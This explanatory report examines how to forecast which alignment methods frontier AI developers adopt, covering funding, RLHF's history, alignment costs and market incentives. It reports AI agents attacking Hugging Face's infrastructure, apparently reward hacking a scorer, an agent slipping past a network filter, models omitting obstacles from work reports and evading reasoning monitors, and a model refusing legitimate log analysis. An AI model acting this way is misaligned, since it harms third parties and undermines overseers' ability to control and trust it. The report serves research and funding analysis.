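# Forecasting which alignment research frontier AI developers will adopt

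## What it means for a developer to adopt alignment research

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest happens at universities, non-profits and government institutes, which often depend on grants. Funders and researchers outside the companies therefore have to forecast which work the developers will use, because they must choose what to support before anyone knows.

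An alignment agenda is a line of research with a shared method and aim. One example is debate, in which two copies of an AI model argue against each other and a human judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that people can judge a dispute over a question they could not have answered alone. Another example is control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, divides the field into projects that prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and projects that design systems that do not attempt them. Control belongs to the first group, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, belongs to the second.

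### Funders outside the companies

Philanthropies often choose projects through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for projects in named research directions. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued one in 2025 and expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months (*A Call for AI Safety Research*). A companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. It puts a star on the funder's favourites and a dagger on areas where applicants face a high bar. Schmidt Sciences offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

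UK AISI also puts public money into alignment research through a fund called the Alignment Project. The first round drew more than 800 applications and made 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. These contributions show that developers are interested in outside alignment research, but a developer that co-funds 60 projects may end up using none of them.

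### Two opposite uses of a forecast

Some funders want to support alignment research that developers will use, because a method can make frontier models safer only if the companies that train those models apply it. The UK government took a similar view when it announced the Alignment Project. It called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, argued that solving alignment would remove that barrier, and invited venture funding for startups that work on the problem.

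Other funders draw the opposite lesson from the same forecast. If a developer would use a method anyway because it serves its business (adoption by default), outside money may add little. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, argues that companies gain commercially from some safety work because it protects their brand and prevents harms that lead to lawsuits or regulation. They therefore spend on it until another dollar brings the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on making models more capable. A grant that supplies some of this work for free does not change that balance, because the company spends less of its own money on it. On this model, commercially useful safety work has roughly zero added effect, whoever does it.

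The argument depends on how closely the outside work substitutes for what the company would have done. The post concedes that people who care about safety probably do the work better than commercial incentives alone would require. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) accepts that funders may waste money by duplicating company research, but makes an exception for safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A company has some incentive to design evaluations that its own models will pass, so independent evaluations remain valuable however many the companies run themselves.

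The argument also doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. In *ceselder's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called alignment probably the biggest bottleneck on selling AI agents, since customers do not want software that leaks their personal data. The person who replied agreed only in part, because research into a model's inner workings, or into preventing a model from secretly scheming against its overseers, seemed unlikely to make AI more profitable. A forecast should therefore cover a particular research agenda, since a single figure for "alignment research" would hide differences that matter to a funder.

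A little arithmetic reconciles the two uses. Let *p*₁ be the chance that developers use a method if a funder supports it, *p*₀ the chance that they use it without that support, and *B* the good that the method would do once in use. Then, roughly:

value of the grant = *B* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose that method X has a 90% chance of being adopted with a grant and 85% without, while method Y has a 30% chance with a grant and 5% without. The grant raises the chance for X by 5 percentage points and the chance for Y by 25. If the two methods would do equal good once adopted, the grant for Y does five times as much good in expectation, even though developers are far less likely to adopt Y. A funder who considers only the chance of adoption with the grant (*p*₁) misses the chance of adoption without it (*p*₀).

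The formula leaves out work that does good even if no developer adopts it. For example, researchers sometimes build a model organism, a model they deliberately give a harmful trait so they can study the trait and its remedies. Delaney and colleagues point out that such a demonstration can also help non-experts understand the danger, and that benefit does not depend on a developer putting anything into a product.

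### Four levels of adoption

Adoption, or uptake, means that a frontier developer uses a method. Developers can commit to a method to very different degrees, so a forecast needs a scale. The table below gives four levels of adoption and the evidence that best establishes each.

| Level | What the developer has done | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by its staff | Employees have released research on the method | Papers, company research blogs | Whether anyone applied the method to a product |
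| Used in testing | The developer has applied the method when examining a model | System cards | Whether the result changed the model or its release |
| Used in training or running a released model | The method helped to shape the model, or operates alongside it in service | System cards, technical reports, product documentation, staff statements | How much the method contributes |
| Kept in later models | The method has survived into successive models | The same documents, across several models | Whether silence means that the developer dropped it |

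Publication is a sign of attention more than of use, but it belongs on the scale because outsiders can observe it most easily. Counting publications requires a rule for which papers are a developer's. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Their search missed some DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere and in others because the title lacked their search terms. For example, Anthropic staff reported on the company's Alignment Science Blog that they had set AI agents to find remedies for alignment failures such as deception, and that the best remedy also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This clearly places the method at the level of publication. To place it higher, a forecaster would need a statement that Anthropic had applied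 the remedy to a model it released or was preparing to release.

The main source for use in testing is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The same technique can be adopted at two levels. For example, a company can use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals to detect a given kind of content or behaviour, in testing by running it during pre-release checks, or in a released model by running it on customers' live conversations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic began analysing model internals in 2025 to study what its models understand about their situation and what they intend. The same report describes methods of this type as "currently not common", so the example only establishes use in testing at one developer.

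Adversarial training has gone further. Developers construct attacks that make a model misbehave and then train the model to handle them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the practice as a standard but flawed defence. Evidence at this level usually shows that a developer uses a method, but not how much the method matters. Anthropic, for example, has said that it trains its Claude models with human feedback, training for selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against a written list of principles. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, concluded in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) that the effect of any one of these techniques was unclear from outside. It also noted that, as of July 2025, the public could read only the May 2023 version of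 the principles and did not know which versions were in production.

Retention is harder still to establish, because training methods change. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the steps that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In 2022 and 2023, the recipe was a single pipeline that ended in reinforcement learning from a model of human preferences (RLHF). By 2024, developers of closed models used many stages of RLHF. In 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central, and in 2026 some developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. A step that learns from human judgements could remain throughout these changes but become less important. Forecasters should decide in advance whether a method in a lesser role still counts as kept.

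Safety frameworks need to be read more cautiously than system cards as evidence of adoption. A framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for and which safeguards it will apply as risk rises. The International AI Safety Report tabulates the frameworks of twelve developers, but notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited and that one study found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly. Some passages do not promise that the developer will use any technique. Amazon's framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, undertakes to foster academic research on "cutting-edge alignment techniques" through research awards and university centres, but the quoted passage names no technique that Amazon applies to its own models. In an interview, an engineer may confirm that a technique is in use without giving the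 model or the date. Such a statement should count as evidence only if it gives both.

These levels measure depth of use, and a method need not pass through them in order. A developer may build a defence into its product without publishing a paper on it.

### Why publication and use come apart

The research developers publish can differ from the research they use. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, and ten concerned robustness, the ability to behave well on unusual or hostile inputs. Yet by 2026 adversarial training, a robustness method, had become standard, while interpretability remained uncommon as a means of assurance. The comparison is rough, since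 a research category is broader than a method and the dates differ, but a forecast based on the number of papers would have wrongly ranked interpretability above robustness.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. As Delaney and colleagues note, research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and a company that publishes it lets competitors benefit too. Publication can also show attackers which defence they have to beat. Some work goes unpublished simply because writing a paper takes time. Interpretability results are fairly harmless to share, whereas some robustness results are safer to withhold, so counts of papers probably understate robustness work the most.

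Other methods have been published but not adopted. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate and similar techniques were speculative and mostly not ready for use. Mathematical proofs that a model will meet a safety condition do not yet scale to large models, according to the International AI Safety Report. A paper can succeed as research by showing that an idea works on a small case, well before the idea is useful to a company with a product to ship.

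Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has adopted a method. The International AI Safety Report discusses methods that use AI to help people judge answers to complex tasks, a family that includes debate, and states that the extent of their use in training the most advanced models "is not publicly known". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards of widely used open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and enters "No Mention" where a developer did not discuss a safety technique. Several techniques received that entry for EXAONE Deep, a model from the Korean company LG AI Research. A forecaster who treats "No Mention" as "not used" will undercount adoption, especially at companies that disclose little.

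### Wording a question that can be scored

To be scorable, a forecast question about adoption must name the method, the level of adoption, the number of developers, the date, and the source that will be used to resolve it. "Will developers take up debate?" is too vague because two informed people could look at the same events and disagree about the answer.

A forecasting question about whether a developer has adopted a method should specify which similar methods count. For debate, it should specify whether the judge can be a model instead of a person. It should also specify whether to include protocols in which one AI criticises another's work, which Open Philanthropy's guide lists separately from debate. Another case to cover is a design for which the Alignment Project gave a grant to LawZero, a non-profit organisation. In that design, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks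 them, which resembles debate but isn't quite the same.

The choice of developers also changes the odds. "At least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind" is harder to meet than "at least two of the twelve developers whose frameworks the International AI Safety Report lists", because the longer list offers more chances to reach two. The deadline should apply to the document that reveals the use, since a company may apply a method in one year and describe it in the next. The resolution criteria should also cover the case where nothing is published, which normally resolves "no".

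Consider two wordings:

- Wording A: Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish research on debate, or report any use of it, by 31 December 2028?
- Wording B: Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state, in a system card or technical report that appears by 31 December 2028, that they used debate to train a released model?

Suppose that by the deadline staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a paper on debate. Anthropic has reported in a system card that it used debate to check answers during pre-release testing, and no developer has reported using it in training. In this invented case, wording A resolves "yes" because all three developers count as adopters, and wording B resolves "no" because none do. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for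 yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to both wordings would score 0.04 on A and 0.64 on B.

Wording B also depends on disclosure as much as on use. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that two developers will train released models with debate, and a 50% chance that both will say so if they do, the right forecast is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Forecasters who ignore disclosure will tend to give forecasts that are too high for secretive companies.

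### From question to forecast

Once the wording is fixed, a forecaster can start from a base rate (the share of similar past cases in which the event happened) and adjust it for the method in question. Four signals help with the adjustment. They overlap with the three incentives (reputation, regulation and usefulness) that Delaney and colleagues used in 2024 to predict what companies would research.

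- Product reliability: developers are more likely to use a method that fixes faults customers notice, such as those that come from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its developers did not intend.
- Cost: uptake is less likely when a method carries a high alignment tax, meaning what it costs in computing, money, delay or lost capability compared with not using it.
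- Legal demand: a developer has a stronger reason to use a method when a law, a regulator or an auditor asks for the result that it produces.
- Recruiting value: a company may support work that attracts skilled researchers and improves its reputation even if the work does little for its products.

A backtest is a better check on each signal than its plausibility, which is a weak reason to trust it. In a backtest, the forecaster applies the rule to past cases with known outcomes and counts how often it would have been right.

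## Signal one: does the method make the product more reliable?

RLHF is the best-documented case of an alignment method that made a product more reliable. It began as safety research in 2017, entered a commercial product in 2022 and was used in the leading chatbots by 2023.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule that awards it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple rule would capture the goal only roughly, and the robot could learn to satisfy the rule without doing what people wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this problem to the wider worry that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from ours. OpenAI's *Learning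 from human preferences* (2017) called the work a step towards safe AI and presented it as typical of the company's safety team.

Their solution was to have people judge behaviour, which is often easier than describing it. The method runs as a loop:

1. An agent acts in its environment, at first at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
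3. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains to get a high score from the reward model and produces new clips for people to compare.

A formula connects the scores to the choices. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the reward model's total scores for two clips, then:

chance that a person prefers A = exp *R*(A) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The training error is the negative logarithm of the chance the formula gave to the person's actual choice. The error is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the less expected choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even careful raters make mistakes.

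The loop needed little human time. Contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward rule for the same trick by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. But OpenAI also reported that a robot that had to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, but the method still rewarded whatever looked right to a person.

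*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the loop to language models. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tuned the summariser to score higher on the reward model.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was an unreliable assistant because it had learned to predict the next word of internet text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI said that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what text would come next on a random web page.

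Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to fix this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, many of which came from its customers. The team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, asked the contractors to rank model outputs, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained GPT-3 to score well on it. The datasets were small for a language model, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the rankings. Raters tested the resulting models, called InstructGPT, by comparing outputs on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training.

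The raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the text supplied.

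These figures measure which outputs OpenAI's raters preferred on the kinds of requests its customers made. Most comparisons had a single rater, and raters agreed only about 73% of the time. However, new raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The safety results were weaker. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The method mainly taught the model to do what the user asked, which is also what a paying customer wants.

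In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed RLHF as a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. RLHF had therefore reached the third level of the adoption scale used here (used in training a released model) at four large developers within about 18 months of becoming OpenAI's default.

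### What a forecaster could have seen before 2022

In 2017, there was little evidence that developers would adopt the method. It had worked on Atari games and simulated robots, but no developer was yet selling a chatbot built with it. DeepMind (2017) pointed out that non-experts could teach the system with little feedback. But The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) noted that harder tasks, such as cooking a meal or sending emails, would need more human feedback and could become expensive.

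In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He also built a prototype with a language model in mid-2017 that did not look promising enough to scale up. A cautious forecaster in 2017 would have had good reason to put the chance of adoption within five years well below 50%.

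By early 2021, a forecaster had much better evidence. The summarisation work had shown that the method worked on language models, which OpenAI sold. GPT-3 often ignored instructions, and users encountered this fault in ordinary use. In January 2021, OpenAI also gave customers an early InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, and repeatedly notified them that it could use their data to train further models. A developer that collects customers' prompts to train a better assistant has already committed to fixing the fault, so the main uncertainty was which training method would fix it best.

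RLHF is a biased test of the signal, in its favor, because people remember RLHF for its success. Other safety methods from 2017 may have looked equally useful on small problems and then disappeared. RLHF is an example of strong product demand, but we can't tell from it how often similar signs mislead.

### Would it have come anyway?

Christiano led much of OpenAI's work on RLHF before he left at the start of 2021. In 2023, he argued that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have taken it up once it did. He thought the main benefit of starting early was a head start on harder problems, such as debate, which also depend on learning from human judgements.

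He also thought that the commercial effect of RLHF had been modest so far. He argued that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, succeeded largely because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In the discussion that followed, a critic called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people.

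The InstructGPT results support the critic on quality, since raters clearly preferred the RLHF model to one trained only on demonstrations. But if that made RLHF commercially valuable, competitors had a stronger reason to develop it themselves, which supports Christiano's view that it would have come anyway. His account also calls for some caution, because he was answering people who blamed his research for speeding up AI. He deserves less blame, as well as less credit, if others would have done the same work.

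This dispute shows that the simple formula for the value of a grant is incomplete, because the chance of adoption without support (*p*₀) depends on the deadline. For RLHF, to use invented figures, it might have been 30% by 2022 and 95% by 2026. A funder who supported the work in 2017 would mostly have sped up adoption, which is valuable only if the extra years lead to something useful.

### What developers use in 2026

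Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards emerged alongside RLHF. Software checks the outcome, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Open-ended tasks such as writing advice have no such check, so researchers have begun to use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model grades the output on each criterion and software combines the grades into one reward. The quality of the training then depends heavily on how well the model grades.

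Each method has a weakness that another can make up for. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that reward models that learn from human preferences suit many tasks but are hard to interpret, while verifiable rewards are reliable but work only where software can check the result. The paper also cites technical reports from developers including DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. Together with the changes in training recipes described earlier, this suggests that product demand is a better predictor of whether developers will keep training models to do what users want than of whether they will keep any particular method. It is safer to forecast that RLHF will remain in use than that it will remain the main source of reward.

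### How agents' failures create demand

AI systems that write code and act on computers can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot. Suppose a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. It can write a program that solves the problem or one that just contains the expected answers. Both earn the reward, but the second fails when a customer gives it new data. This is reward hacking, the same kind of failure as the robot hand in front of the camera, and here it makes the product defective.

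A much more serious failure came in July 2026. *When guardrails go wrong* describes how OpenAI researchers, while testing a system, accidentally let it attack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, the attack was an extreme case of reward hacking.

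The same incident showed that a safety measure can make a product less reliable. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercial language model, the model refused on safety grounds, and the company had to use GLM 5.2, an open model, instead. Customers notice unnecessary refusals as readily as mistakes, so a method that makes a model safer but causes it to refuse legitimate work can lose commercial support.

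OpenAI responded by slowing down. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training and other tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI later described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back, which leaves open a future release.

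OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out what the company had changed:

- It trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation.
- Teams of its strongest models try to escape from this environment, to check that it holds.
- It monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.
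- It requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use.
- It measures monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Most of these measures belong to the control agenda. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. After the incident, a forecaster should therefore have raised the odds for monitoring and containment much more than for interpretability or debate. This evidence is one company's description of its own practice, and it shows that OpenAI uses these methods but not how well they work.

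### Does demand settle at the level of visible failures?

The Effective Altruism Forum post that treated some grants as substitutes for company spending also argues that the Hugging Face attack sharply increased the commercial incentive to invest in safety and security. It describes a feedback loop in which too little safety work leads to visible failures, which make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, and effort rises. Awareness and effort grow more slowly, or fall, when safety work prevents failures. Effort therefore tends towards a level that depends on how many failures people see, and this level rises as models become more capable and harder to align.

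An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *C* be the difficulty of keeping models safe, *S* the total safety effort and *V* the number of visible failures in a year, with *V* = *C*/*S*. Suppose companies adjust their own effort until the total is four times the number of failures, so *S* = 4*V*. If *C* is 25, effort settles at 10 and failures at 2.5. If *C* rises to 100, effort settles at 20 and failures at 5. If a funder supplies 3 units of the same work when *C* is 25, companies reduce their share to 7 and total effort stays at 10.

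By this argument, outside money adds most when it funds work that doesn't affect visible failures. The post's examples are ambitious alignment research and ways to verify international treaties. The same argument implies that developers will adopt methods that prevent the most recent embarrassing failure from happening again.

The events of 2026 fit this prediction, but they are a weak test. OpenAI expanded the methods most closely connected to the July attack. But a company can also react to failures that the public never sees, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model. The July incident had already raised the company's standards by then, so that decision doesn't settle the question. A stronger test is whether effort falls after a long period without incidents, and too little time has passed to know.

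The argument's main weakness is that unnoticed failures create no demand. If only a quarter of failures are noticed in the calculation above, with *C* at 25, effort settles at 5 instead of 10. Actual failures then double from 2.5 to 5, but the company appears to be getting safer because visible failures fall from 2.5 to 1.25.

There is some evidence that a model's failures can go unnoticed. Casper and colleagues report a study in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time to look for them. Because RLHF rewards what people approve of, it can also teach a model to hide mistakes or to sound confident when it is wrong. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card for OpenAI's November 2026 models, in which OpenAI found that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports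 on their work. A customer who receives such a report may never know that anything went wrong. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These findings, which OpenAI published, show that testing can reveal failures that customers would miss. It is less clear what the company will do about these failures. thezvi sees no plan to fix the models' growing ability to evade monitors, while OpenAI says it is developing better ways to measure monitorability and studying what affects it. Measuring the problem is a form of adoption, but a forecaster should not count it as a fix.

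*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers will probably accept more risk than is best for society, but only up to some threshold. If no major catastrophe has happened by the time they deploy a very capable system, they may underestimate the danger. The essay leaves open whether decision-makers will be too cautious or not cautious enough, since people tend to dislike risk but also judge rare disasters badly. Either way, product demand is a poor guide to methods that address rare, severe events.

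### When the customer pays for the failure

Most companies that use frontier models buy access to them and build their own products on top, and their customers blame them when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study who will pay for safety in this arrangement. In the model, one provider sells language model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency bears the cost.

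In the model, the provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, decides how much extra safety data to collect for itself, and competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = *a* + *b*/*N*^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect safety training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the model learns from it. The provider's data count for less than a firm's own because they are less relevant to the firm's work. If the provider's data transfer at a rate of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth about 100 of the firm's own.

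Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but the fees it negotiates with each one separately give it only part of that benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal.

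Suppose that firms pay a subscription, that the provider's bargaining power gives it half of the gains from each deal, and that its data transfer at a rate of 0.5. If the firms also collect their own data, the formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would maximise joint profit. The firms make up the difference, so the final product is just as safe, but making it safe costs more. If the firms collect no data of their own, no one makes up the provider's shortfall.

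The result assumes that there is only one provider, that the firms are identical, that accidents do not directly damage the provider's reputation, and that more safety data never make the model less useful. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is legally liable. In reality, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, and a provider with a reputation for unreliable models could lose business. The analysis covers only small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which was caused by OpenAI's own tests rather than by a customer's use of its models.

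Tsoy's model is therefore most useful for everyday product faults. It suggests that a developer may not adopt a better training method even when a fault is costly and obvious to customers, because the customers may pay to work around it.

### A checklist for product reliability

Four questions help a forecaster judge whether a failure will create demand for a particular method:

- Can customers see the failure? They notice an ignored instruction at once, but may never notice an omission from a report.
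- Does it happen often? Frequent faults create steady pressure, while a rare fault needs to be severe to have the same effect.
- Can people trace it to the model? If the cause could be a customer's software or a badly designed test, the developer has less reason to change how it trains the model.
- Does this method fix it better than a patch would? A patch is a cheaper change around the model, such as an output filter, a tighter permission or a different prompt.

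The table applies the questions to the cases above. The entries are judgements, and the coding row describes the general problem, not a particular product.

| Failure | Visible to customers? | Frequent? | Traceable to the model? | Method better than a patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ignores instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: RLHF beat better prompts |
| Coding model games its tests | Often only later | Depends on the task | Partly: the tests may be weak | Uncertain: better tests may be enough |
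| Agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, through public reports | No, but severe | Yes, along with the sandbox | For containment, yes; for alignment training, unclear |
| Model omits obstacles from reports | Rarely | Unknown | Hard to establish | Unknown |

The last question deserves the most weight because developers may still patch a failure that meets the other three conditions. The InstructGPT team tested whether a patch would be enough by giving GPT-3 a better prompt, and raters still preferred the RLHF model 71% of the time. A forecaster should look for the same kind of comparison for a new method, ideally on real customers' tasks. If nobody has compared the method with the simplest patch, demand for a fix is weak evidence that developers will choose that method.

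## Signal two: what does the method cost, and would developers find it anyway?

Developers have a reason to fix a fault that customers notice, but they may still reject a particular fix because it costs too much. This cost is called the alignment tax. A high tax makes developers less likely to use a method. If the tax is very low and the method also improves the product, developers are likely to use it without anyone's help, which lowers the value of a grant.

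### Five parts of the tax

A method can be cheap in one respect and expensive in another, so it helps to price five parts separately:

- Extra computing: what a safeguard uses each time the model answers a customer.
- Lost capability: the drop in a model's scores or usefulness after safety training.
- Wrong refusals: harmless requests that the model or its filter turns away.
- Engineering work: the staff time needed to build a method and fit it into existing systems.
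- Delay: the weeks or months by which a method, or the checks that go with it, postpones a model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that a safeguard a company can deploy should add only modest computation and delay, let users watch an answer appear as the model writes it, and rarely block legitimate requests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measure the tax by how complex a method is and how much general capability the model loses, and say that developers are more likely to use a method when both are low.

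Neither list includes delay, though it can be the largest cost. The prospectus that Anthropic published in October for its sale of shares disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer was a similar cost. Both companies accepted temporary delays, but a method that slows a developer permanently is harder to accept. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and concludes that the company will not slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does too. The prospectus may understate what Anthropic would do, because companies write these documents for investors, who dislike open-ended costs. Even so, a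 method whose main cost is lasting delay is unlikely to be adopted unless rivals accept the same delay.

### A method with a low tax

Tice and colleagues offer their own method as an example of a low tax. A language model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining), and some of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of added, invented documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

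The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. On scenarios related to the added documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap remained after further training as an assistant. With a prompt for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%.

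The method takes little engineering work, because a developer only has to change its mix of training text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The effect on capability is more debatable. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, a drop that Tice and colleagues call minimal. A company that competes on benchmark scores might disagree, especially about PIQA, a reasoning test. The ordinary model scored 66% on it, while the model trained with the documents throughout scored 55%. Adding the documents only at the end reduced that loss to three points.

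The team trained each model once, at a size far below the frontier, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also assumed that a low tax makes adoption more likely. Their experiments measured the tax but did not observe any developer's decision.

### Methods that companies are unlikely to pay for

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods and asked, among other things, whether an unwillingness to pay would keep each one out of use. They judged RLHF affordable, along with three relatives or add-ons: feedback from an AI instead of a person, training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, and adjusting the internal signals that correspond to traits such as honesty. They left debate as uncertain. For the remaining two methods, they expect that private frontier developers will be unlikely to pay, because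 they would risk falling behind:

- Scientist AI would replace an agent that pursues goals with a system that only explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is. Its long-term plan involves training new components from scratch, and Dung and Mai expect the result to be substantially less capable than today's models for the foreseeable future.
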